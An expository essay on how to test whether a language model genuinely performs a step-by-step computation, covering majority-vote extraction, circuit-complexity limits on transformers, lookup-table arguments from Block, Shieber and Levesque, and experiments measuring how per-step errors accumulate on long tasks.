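With an error rate of 10% and 50 votes, five votes are wrong on average, and the majority vote fails only if at least 25 are wrong. The probability of that is at most exp(−16), or about 1 in 9 million, and its exact value is about 1 in a trillion. A model with an error rate of 40% needs 800 votes for the same bound.

If the error rate is above one half, voting may not help. For example, a model that always mixes up cups 1 and 2 in its answer, but is otherwise right, gives the same wrong answer no matter how the extractor disguises the sequence.

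If each challenge has 20 steps, a model with an error rate of 10% or more passes the test with 550 challenges and 22 allowed mistakes with probability below one in a million. So if we set κ to one in a million, any model with a higher chance of passing has an error rate below 10%. The extractor can then answer *any* 20-step sequence by asking the model 50 questions, with at most a 1 in 9 million chance of error. The result also covers shorter sequences, because the extractor can add steps that leave the cups where they are, but it doesn't cover longer ones.

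The guarantee applies to the model and the extractor together. If a model always fails when all 20 rearrangements are the same, its score on a random test barely drops, because such sequences are extremely rare. Someone who gives the model one of these sequences directly will get a wrong answer, but the extractor will almost certainly get the right one.

If the 50-question vote fails more often than 1 time in 9 million on even one sequence, the model must be wrong on more than 10% of random sequences, so its chance of answering k random challenges without a mistake is below 0.9ᵏ. In general, a model might fail only on inputs so rare that a random test would almost never include one. For the cup task, the extractor can repair failures that rare, and any it can't repair are common enough for a random test to find.

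### Why some transformers should fail a constant share of challenges

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some models can't do the cup task at every length, even with an extractor. The argument compares two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, which theorists define by the circuits that solve them. A circuit is a network of gates, each turning several bits into one.

TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The gates can have any number of inputs and can count, for example by outputting 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

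William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that, under mild limits on arithmetic precision, a transformer that answers without writing anything first can solve only problems in TC0. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, and a few layers of counting gates can do the arithmetic in each transformer layer.

The cup task is *complete* for NC1, because Barrington's theorem gives a simple way to rewrite any NC1 problem as a sequence of rearrangements of five cups. If TC0 circuits could do the cup task at every length, they could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

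Suppose now that a transformer answers at once and is wrong on at most 10% of random sequences at every length beyond some point.

1. For sequences of n steps, place 15n copies of the transformer side by side. Give each copy its own random rearrangements and take a majority vote.
2. On any one sequence, the vote fails with probability at most exp(−4.8n), which is slightly less than 1 in 120ⁿ.
3. There are 120ⁿ sequences, so by the union bound, the chance that the vote fails on any of them is below 1. At least one choice of random rearrangements must therefore work for every sequence, and we can build that choice into the circuit.
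4. The copies all work at the same time, and merging, undoing and voting add only a fixed number of layers. The result is a TC0 circuit that does the cup task perfectly. A lookup table can take care of the finitely many shorter lengths.

TC0 and NC1 would then be the same. Both classes here allow a separate circuit for each length, which step 3 requires. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer that answers at once is wrong on more than 10% of random sequences at infinitely many lengths. At those lengths, the chance of a perfect score falls exponentially with the number of challenges. The same argument works for any error rate below one half.

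However, these lengths may all be far longer than any a tester would use. A transformer can shorten the work by merging the rearrangements in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) use this approach in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* for machines with a fixed number of states, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length. Twenty steps take five rounds of merging, and 1,000 steps take ten. In a discussion on the blog Computational Complexity (2025), one participant acknowledged that such theoretical limits are hard to match with real networks, since even a "shallow" one has hundreds of layers. The theorem therefore gives no particular reason to expect a failure at 20 steps.

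### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

A standard conjecture is that TC0 and NC1 differ, but *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still described the question as open on 10 August 2026. Known lower bounds are far too weak to settle it. The entry's main example, from 1997, is that a threshold circuit with d layers needs about n^(1 + 1/2.41ᵈ) wires to decide whether n bits contain an odd or even number of ones. For five layers and a million bits, that is about 1.2 million wires, hardly more than one per bit.

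Separating the classes directly would require ruling out circuits of every polynomial size, including n¹⁰⁰. *Amplifying Lower Bounds by Means of Self-Reducibility* (Allender and Koucký, 2009) showed that a much smaller bound would be enough, because many problems in NC1 break down into shorter versions of themselves.

Suppose a TC0 circuit for the cup task needs n³ wires for n steps, which is 10¹⁸ for a million steps. We can split the sequence into blocks of 100 steps and use a small circuit to merge each block into one rearrangement. We then do the same with the 10,000 results, and again with the remaining 100. This triples the number of layers but takes only about 10¹⁰ wires. Smaller blocks and more rounds bring the exponent as close to 1 as we like, so if TC0 circuits can solve such a problem at all, they can do so with n^(1+ε) wires for every ε above zero. Proving that circuits of every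 fixed depth need at least n^1.01 wires for such a problem would therefore be enough to separate the classes.

AI systems have proved several famous lower bounds since August. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication that matches the best known algorithm. But these results are about circuits that do arithmetic on numbers, whereas TC0 and NC1 circuits work on bits and may be more powerful. According to the Computational Complexity blog's post *VP ≠ VNP* (24 November 2026), the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. The blog covered many of that autumn's AI proofs, but by 3 December it had not reported one that settles TC0 versus NC1. The claim that transformers must fail at infinitely many lengths therefore still seems to depend on a conjecture,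 though at the current pace that could soon change.

### How written-out reasoning removes the limit

The TC0 limit applies only to a model that must answer without first writing out its reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for each new token (a word or part of a word), and each run can use the tokens written before it. The number of operations it can do in sequence therefore grows with the length of the text, even if the user never sees the reasoning.

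In the cup task, the model can write down the row after each step. Each new row depends only on the previous row and the next rearrangement, so the model has only 14,400 cases to handle, however long the sequence is. Writing a fixed number of extra tokens wouldn't remove the limit, because the total number of layers would still be fixed.

Brösamle and Eckstein prove a more general result about Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For any Turing machine and any time limit, some transformer can imitate the machine within that limit by writing out its steps. The number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of steps plus the length of the input. The transformer's depth and width must also grow, but only with the logarithm of the time limit.

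Many earlier proofs assumed more precise arithmetic than real models use, or a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein use standard attention and calculate that rounding to a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also analyse models that periodically write a summary and continue from the summary alone. The longest stretch of text such a model has to read depends on how much memory the Turing machine uses, rather than how long it runs.

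These theorems show that a suitable transformer exists, but training may not produce it. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search method on Sudoku puzzles. Models that wrote summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that wrote one continuous text failed beyond a certain length. Larger models could handle longer texts, but increasing the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

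The same model may therefore pass a long cup test when it can write out its steps and fail when it has to answer immediately. If it can write them out, the TC0 argument no longer gives a reason to expect failure, however long the test is. But the majority-vote argument still applies, because it depends only on the model's answers. If the extractor can't get reliable answers from the model, the model is wrong on more than 10% of random sequences, and its chance of a perfect score falls exponentially.

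## Ruling out memorised answers

A model that passes a long test can very probably answer most possible challenges correctly, including those the verifier never sent. But a lookup table with the answer to every challenge would also pass, however many the verifier sends. For the three-step cup task, this table would have only 1,728,000 entries. To rule it out, the tester has to make each challenge so long that no table could contain more than a tiny share of the possible challenges.

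### A machine that looks up its replies

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used a lookup table to argue that no test of behaviour can establish intelligence. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956. Block builds the table from every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are only finitely many, and a team of programmers keeps those that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

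1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
4. This continues until the hour is over.

In another version, the programmers store a tree with one reply to each thing the judge might type, so they don't have to store the same opening many times.

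Block's machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, so it has a general capacity for sensible conversation. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever reply. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. A judge who sees only the behaviour can't check that processing, since a table of stored replies could pass any test of fixed length.

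Block answered the objection that the programmers have to know the length of the test in advance by noting that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. He estimated the size of the table from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Assuming that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100, he got 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that it might even be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible.

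Defenders of the test could instead count a system as intelligent only if it avoids this exponential growth. Block answered that doing so would concede his point, because this is a condition on what happens inside the system.

### More storage than the universe has

Shieber agreed that the machine is logically possible and that the definition needs a condition on how a system works internally. But he argued, in three steps, that a conversation can test whether a system meets this condition.

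1. If a prover passes enough random challenges, it is very probably right on more than half of all possible inputs, as the sampling argument showed.
2. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so a table needs about 2ⁿ⁻¹ entries to be right on half of them. Each extra bit of input doubles the table.
3. If nothing can store more than S bits, no table can be right on half of all inputs much longer than log₂ S bits.

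The argument needs the first step because a table of answers to only the questions asked would be small, with a size proportional to the length of the test. The exponential growth comes from also having to cover the inputs that the prover could have received but didn't.

For S, Shieber used the storage capacity of the whole universe. He assumed that each bit needs a cube with sides of at least the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists expect any attempt to store information at a smaller scale to create a black hole. This gives 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. If the universe is 15 billion years old, the part of it that could affect any one place has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. The total is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰.

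The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 664, which Shieber rounds to 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, or five per word, so this is about 140 words. A judge speaking 200 words a minute would say that much in less than a minute. The table needs entries only for the different things the judge might say, so the machine's replies make the conversation longer without adding entries.

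The result depends very little on the exact storage limit. Shieber gives two estimates lower than his own, and also considers what would happen if his own were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Assumed storage limit | Bits of input | Words | Time to say them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁰ bits, from a count of quantum states | 299 | 60 | 18 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰ bits, from the holographic principle | 399 | 80 | 24 seconds |
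| 10²⁰⁰ bits, Shieber's first estimate | 664 | 133 | 40 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰⁰ bits | 3,986 | 797 | 4 minutes |

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the universe can store only a finite amount of information. According to the holographic principle, the limit for any region depends on its surface area, no matter how finely matter can be divided. Shieber therefore rejected Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter.

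The 2007 estimate also relies on the age of the universe. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the estimate by accounting for communication time. In his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he gives the new limit as a few seconds of conversation and says the calculation assumes only the laws of physics.

### Replies from Block's side

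Shieber's calculation doesn't affect Block's claim about what is logically possible. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes several philosophers who accept Block's verdict on the machine. Two of their arguments don't depend on whether anyone could build it. Robert Kirk writes that matching a conversation against stored ones is automatic and requires no intelligence. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up in a table, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

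Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot think Block's argument matters only if Turing was trying to define thinking. If Turing meant only that any machine that passes his test in the actual world is thinking, then a machine that can't exist is not a counterexample. A tester can take the same view, since they will only test provers that exist.

Block had another reply that is more relevant to testers. People misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that does only as well as most people might not need the full table. A few stored trees could be enough if the programmers added tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and giving a standard response.

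McDermott doubts that such tricks would help much. He limits the judge to 500 characters per turn, mostly from the 10,000 most common words, and still counts about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs. Over 50 turns, that gives about 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰ conversations. (His paper has 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a multiplication error.) He thinks that building a program that passed with a store of practical size would take serious research on language and knowledge, rather than a few tricks added to a table. A language model that can converse for an hour is such a program.

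Block also described machines that need no table. One computes the movements of every particle in a person's body and types what the person would have typed. Its storage needn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so Shieber's argument doesn't exclude it, although Block thought it arguably lacked intelligence too.

Block argues that passing a Turing test isn't sufficient for intelligence. Shieber claims only that this argument fails. He doesn't claim that passing is sufficient, and he leaves open that another argument against it might succeed.

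### Adding numbers from a book

John Searle's Chinese Room is a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. Searle argued that this person wouldn't understand Chinese even after memorising the book. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) replied that this depends on the book. He moved the debate to addition because lists of numbers are easier to count than sensible conversations.

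In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up each sum in Book A. The book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reach a page with the sum. Levesque agrees that this person isn't adding, but Book A needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries.

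The table below gives the sizes of Book A and two smaller tables that Levesque mentions, counting only the bits needed to write down the sums.

| Numbers to add | Entries | Storage for the sums |
|---|---|---|
| Two with six digits | 10¹² | 2.6 terabytes |
| Two with ten digits | 10²⁰ | about 440 exabytes (440 million terabytes) |
| Twenty with ten digits | 10²⁰⁰ | about 4 × 10²⁰¹ bits |

In 2009, Levesque wrote that a typical computer would struggle to store the smallest of these tables, which now fits on one ordinary disk drive. He put the table for two ten-digit numbers at the limit of what anyone could build. Book A is impossible because it needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque assumed the universe has 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, so each would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ sums. With the usual estimate of about 10⁸⁰ atoms, each would have to store 10¹²⁰. A book with only 10²⁰ of the entries would almost never contain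 a randomly chosen list, since the probability is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains the 100 sums of two single digits, with instructions for using them. The person adds up the last digits of all twenty numbers, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest to the next column, and repeats this for each column to the left. Levesque argues that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

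Book C combines a table with a procedure. The person looks up the sum of two ten-digit numbers in a table with 10²⁰ entries, then uses the table to add each remaining number, following separate instructions for the carries. Levesque counts this as adding too. Book C treats each ten-digit number as a single digit in base 10¹⁰, whereas Book B works in base 10. He thinks the important difference is that Books B and C are easy to adapt to longer lists, while Book A can't go beyond the lists it contains.

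He concludes that anyone who gets these sums right without outside help must be breaking the numbers into parts and combining the results, which is what addition is. If he is right, passing the test shows that the prover is adding, but not whether it works in base 2, 10 or 100.

### More challenges and longer challenges

If a table of memorised answers has gaps, the chance of a false pass falls exponentially with the number of challenges. A complete table would pass any number of challenges, but its size grows exponentially with the length of each one, so making the challenges longer creates gaps that sending more of them can expose.

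Suppose a prover in the cup task has a table of answers to 10¹² different challenges and guesses at random whenever a challenge isn't in it. The verifier sends ten challenges and requires every answer to be right.

| Steps per challenge | Possible challenges | Share in the table | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | all | 100% |
| 6 | 3.0 × 10¹² | 33% | 1 in 48,000 |
| 7 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3% | 1 in 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |
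| 20 | 3.8 × 10⁴¹ | 3 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 6.2 × 10²⁰ |

If each challenge has five steps, the prover would pass a test of a million challenges as easily as a test of ten. At seven steps, its table of memorised answers is almost useless. Making challenges longer than that hardly changes the result, because the prover is already guessing nearly every time. A single 20-step challenge isn't enough, because a guesser still gets it right 1 time in 120.

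### The largest table a language model could hold

For a language model, we can use the size of the model instead of the size of the universe. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, so 10¹³ bits is a reasonable round figure for a large model. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹³ is 43.2, so even if every bit stored the answer to one yes-or-no question, the model couldn't store answers to all possible inputs of a length much greater than 43 bits. Doubling the storage adds one bit to this limit, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about ten.

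In the cup task, each final order takes about 6.9 bits to store. The answers to all five-step challenges would take 1.7 × 10¹¹ bits, which is well within the available storage. The answers to all six-step challenges would take about twice the available storage, and the answers to all seven-step challenges would take about 250 times as much as is available. For 20 steps, the model could store answers to at most about 4 in every 10³⁰ challenges, so a model that gets 90% of them right must be doing something other than recalling stored answers.

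If the model can also search disks or the web, the tester should count that storage too. But even 10²⁴ bits, a hundred billion times as much, would hold complete tables only up to 11 steps.

Addition gives a similar result. A table of 10¹² sums would take 3.5 × 10¹³ bits for the sums alone, more than three times the storage assumed here, but would cover only one in 10⁸ pairs of ten-digit numbers. Even one correct sum for a random pair is therefore strong evidence that the prover isn't relying on a table.

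These calculations use the number of random bits in a challenge, not its length in words. If the verifier fixes 18 of the 20 rearrangements and draws the other two at random, there are only 14,400 possible challenges, and a small table can hold the answers to all of them. The same problem arises when a generator produces long texts from a 16-bit seed.

### Short rules that need no table

The storage argument rules out only provers that keep a separate entry for each input, so a prover could still use a short rule that covers many inputs at once. Even a rule as simple as a + b = b + a lets a table of sums cover twice as many pairs with the same number of entries.

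Suppose a verifier gives the prover twenty random ten-digit numbers, as in the Summation Room, but asks only whether their sum is odd or even. There are still 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, far too many to store in a table. Yet a prover can always answer correctly by counting the numbers that end in an odd digit, without adding them.

Other rules are wrong only occasionally. If the question is whether the sum is above 100 billion, the prover can use just the first three digits of each number and assume an average value for the rest. This gives the wrong answer for about one in 3,000 random lists, because the true sum is rarely close enough to 100 billion for the estimate to fall on the wrong side. The prover would therefore pass a test of 100 challenges, with no mistakes allowed, about 97% of the time.

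Neither rule works when the verifier asks for the full sum. In the cup task, the verifier also asks for the full order, so a prover that only counts odd rearrangements fails. But the number of possible inputs doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

A prover can also pass without a table or a rule by forwarding the challenges. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other. The program is based on Block's story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A prover in the cup test could forward every challenge to a more capable model, so the tester needs to know what the answering system is connected to.

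### Turning a program into a table

McDermott also questions Block's premise that the table obviously has no intelligence. He agrees that a table written by people would only pass on their intelligence, so he imagines one generated from a program. Suppose a program models a person's mind well enough to converse for an hour. A software tool then rewrites the program without changing any of its replies. Wherever the program reads a message, the tool creates a separate branch for every message the judge could send. Each branch has a known message, so the tool can work out the reply in advance and store it. Once it has done this for every turn, only Block's table is left.

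McDermott asks where in this process the intelligence disappears. No single rewriting step seems to remove it, so he argues that we can't just assume the table lacks whatever mental states the program had. His argument depends on the premise that a program could have mental states, which he considers an open possibility.

The same rewriting works on a program for the cup task. The original program repeats one instruction, "update the row". Writing out the first step separately for each rearrangement gives 120 branches. Doing the same for the second step gives 14,400, and for the third 1,728,000. These final branches form a table, each with a stored final order. No test with three-step challenges can distinguish this table from the original program.

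But the tool carried out all the updates when it built the table, so answering from the table involves no updates. To handle a challenge with a fourth step, the original program repeats its instruction once more, whereas the table has to become 120 times as large.

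## Long input sequences and errors at each step

Longer challenges make a table of memorised answers useless, but they also give a capable model more chances to make a mistake. A model that updates the row of cups correctly 99% of the time will probably get a 100-step challenge wrong. The chance of passing falls exponentially with length for a model that knows the procedure but carries it out imperfectly, as it does for one that guesses.

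### How small error rates add up

Per-step accuracy is the probability that a model carries out the next step correctly when all earlier steps were correct. If this accuracy is a at every step and the model never repairs a mistake, an n-step run succeeds with probability aⁿ. The cup task fits this formula well because a wrong row stays wrong unless a later mistake cancels the first.

| Per-step accuracy | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with even odds |
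|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* solves the formula for the length at which a model succeeds with probability s, which is ln(s)/ln(a). For a 50% chance of success, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can complete runs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. A 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps requires a per-step accuracy of 99.93%. A one-step test with 100 questions usually wouldn't distinguish a model this accurate from one that is 99.5% accurate, since both would usually score 99 or 100.

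The formula also applies to the earlier cup tests. A model that is right on 99% of 20-step challenges makes a mistake about once in 2,000 steps, while one that is right on 90% makes a mistake about once in 190. A test that passes the first model and fails the second is measuring how often they make mistakes.

If a model corrects nine out of ten errors before moving on, it can run ten times as long with about the same chance of failure. To interpret a result on long runs, a tester therefore has to know whether the model could check its work.

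### Telling slips from inability

A single failure on a long input is weak evidence that a model is guessing. On a 1,000-step cup challenge, a model with 99.9% per-step accuracy fails 63% of the time, and a pure guesser fails 99% of the time. One failure therefore raises the odds of a guesser relative to the capable model by a factor of only about 1.6. Ten failures in a row would be strong evidence against 99.9% accuracy, but they wouldn't distinguish a guesser from a model with 99% per-step accuracy, which would also almost never answer correctly.

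Testing at several lengths helps distinguish different kinds of failure. If errors are independent and a model has the same probability a of getting each step right, the logarithm of its success rate on n steps is n × ln(a), so its graph against n is a straight line that starts at zero. Other kinds of failure give other shapes. In a made-up example with four models, three are right on 45% of 80-step challenges, so a test at that length alone wouldn't distinguish them.

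| What goes wrong | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps | Graph of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at a constant rate | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% | straight line down from zero |
| Slips that grow more common | 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% | curve that bends downwards |
| Only some sequences are possible | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | flat line below zero |
| The model loses track after 30 steps | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% | sudden drop to the level of guessing |

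Real results can mix these. If some sequences are harder than others, the hard ones fail first, and the curve flattens as the length grows. The graph also becomes unreliable once successes are rare. With 200 challenges and a 5% success rate, the tester sees only about ten successes, and when the success rate is below 1 in 120, a cup test can't distinguish success from luck. For a fixed number of runs and a constant slip rate, the best length for estimating that rate is where about a fifth of the runs succeed.

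If the model is already allowed to write out its work, the tester can ask for the row after every step and record where the first mistake occurs. This gives much more information than the final order alone. A model that makes its first mistake at step 700 can clearly apply a rearrangement.

### Random Turing machines, one transition at a time

Lima and colleagues recorded the first mistake this way in their 2026 experiment with 116 random Turing machines. The instructions broke each transition into seven small operations, such as finding the current state and looking up the matching rule. The model carried out one transition per turn and returned the new tape. A program then checked the tape and stopped the run at the first error.

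Each of the four models attempted every machine twice. In one run, each call included the whole conversation so far. In the other, the researchers trimmed the history so that each call included only the instructions, the rules and the current tape.

| Model | Input tokens, full history | Input tokens, trimmed | Finished any 128-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9 million | 2.0 million | with full history |
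| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 million | 0.7 million | with full history |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.4 million | 1.3 million | no |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.1 million | 1.4 million | no |

Gemini with full history did best throughout, and GPT-5.2 with full history came second on longer runs. With trimmed history, every call sends roughly the same amount of text, so the token totals roughly indicate how many transitions each model attempted. GPT-5.4 appears to have got about twice as far as GPT-5.2 in this mode, although GPT-5.2 did better with the full history. These models all date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

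Lima and colleagues report that Gemini's accuracy falls below 25% from 60 transitions onward, and they interpret this as the model getting a transition right only about 25% of the time. But they calculate accuracy at step i by dividing the number of runs with at least i correct transitions by the number of runs in which the machine needs at least i. Because a run ends at its first error, this is the share of runs with no mistakes through step i, not the model's accuracy on a single transition.

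If a quarter of the runs survive 60 transitions, the average accuracy per transition is 0.25^(1/60), or about 97.7%, not 25%. Some of Gemini's runs reached step 128. If its accuracy per transition had been only 25% from step 60 onward, a run that got that far would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next ten transitions.

The survival figures also come from few machines. Only 44 of the 116 need 60 or more transitions, so 25% means 11 runs. After step 64, half of those machines have halted and are no longer counted, and the measured accuracy can rise if the remaining runs were more accurate.

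Output limits matter little in this design because each reply covers one transition. The model also can't correct an earlier mistake. But stopping at the first error hides what a model does after a mistake, and the survival share alone doesn't show whether mistakes are independent.

### The same model on three tasks

In the tag-system test, Wu and colleagues asked models for up to 30 successive strings in one reply and counted a run as passed only if every string was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 94% of runs, Grok 3 86%, DeepSeek-V3 82%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69% and GPT-4.1 26%. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, passed 45%. This may be because replies were limited to 16,384 tokens, which a model that reasons at length would reach sooner.

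Gemini is the only model with usable figures from all three of this test, the Turing machine experiment, and the running-total task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Converting its results with the aⁿ formula gives quite different per-step accuracies across the three.

| Task | Result for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine, one transition per turn | about 25% of runs correct up to step 60 | 97.7% |
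| Tag system, all strings in one reply | 94% of runs correct up to step 30 | 99.8% |
| Running total, all numbers in one reply | 80% of totals correct with 120 numbers | 99.8% |

The model's error rate per step is about ten times higher on the Turing machines, where each step involves seven operations and copying a tape that can reach 64 symbols or more. Per-step accuracy is therefore specific to the model, task and instructions, so a tester can't assume it will hold on another task.

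Even within one task, the steps may not be equally hard. The strings in a tag system tend to grow, because each step adds three letters on average and deletes only two. By step 300 the model may have to copy hundreds of letters. Wu and colleagues let Gemini continue on ten systems for up to 1,000 steps, with a limit of about a million tokens. Its first mistakes came between step 16 and step 683. A constant error rate would also produce a wide spread, but at the rate implied by the 30-step test, there was only about a 6% chance that all ten runs would fail by step 683. Later steps may therefore have been harder, though ten runs aren't enough to be sure. The cup task avoids this problem because the row always has five numbers.

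### When one mistake leads to others

The aⁿ formula assumes that a mistake doesn't affect the chance of further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this with its running-total task, in which the model received one new word per turn. In the first experiments, models had to answer without reasoning beforehand.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers also checked whether each turn was right given the total the model had just reported, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate couldn't explain the results.

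The model might have done worse because the conversation was longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these two causes, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start for the smaller models, but almost perfect for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further in models of every size. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning* and suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of errors probably continues with more of them.

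Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers. Removing most of the history also helped models that couldn't reason first, because their old mistakes were no longer in the input.

This seems to conflict with the Turing machine experiment, where models did better with the full history. But those runs stopped at the first mistake, so the history contained only correct transitions, each with an explanation. Lima and colleagues suspect that these acted as worked examples. If a tester lets a model continue after a mistake, the full history could easily make it do worse.

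When asked to check their earlier totals, Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled the available context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Letting a model correct its errors therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate for more steps, and in this case the checks ran into an output limit that otherwise wouldn't have mattered.

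The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5, the best model in the September 2025 test, reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean about one error in 9,750 additions.

### Errors that build up before they show

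If a model's errors at each step are independent, some short runs will fail. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) sent about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, covering eight repetitive tasks that included reversing lists, adding long numbers and following a chain of linear equations. Accuracy instead usually stayed near 100% up to some length and then fell, and the aⁿ formula fitted poorly.

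They attribute this to small inaccuracies in attention that add up over the text. The model picks the right token until the total crosses a threshold, and then it picks a wrong one. Because the tokens are so similar, the inaccuracies tend to push in the same direction, so the errors at different points in the output are correlated.

Their formula has two parameters: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

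accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this formula, using r = 1/5,000, with independent slips that give the same accuracy at length 80.

| Length | Independent slips | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | almost 100% |
| 40 | 74% | 96% |
| 80 | 54% | 54% |
| 160 | 29% | 18% |
| 320 | 9% | 5% |

If errors accumulate like this, a perfect score on short challenges is little evidence of how a model will do on challenges four times as long. A tester who saw 96% accuracy at length 40 and assumed errors were independent would predict 92% at length 80, but the model's accuracy would be only 54%.

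The formula has two adjustable parameters where aⁿ has one, so it should fit somewhat better even if it doesn't describe the errors better. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was switching between methods. When they told it exactly which steps to follow, its results matched the formula.

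Another of their experiments helps distinguish slips from inability. They asked Gemini Flash to multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, so that each digit carried a label for its place. Its accuracy rose above that of the larger Gemini Pro with an ordinary prompt, so Flash could evidently multiply longer numbers than its earlier failures suggested.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

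In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which set off a public argument about what failures on long tasks prove. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, and the model had to list them all.

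In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had used only part of their 64,000-token budget. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop a general ability to solve such problems and were poor at following exact steps.

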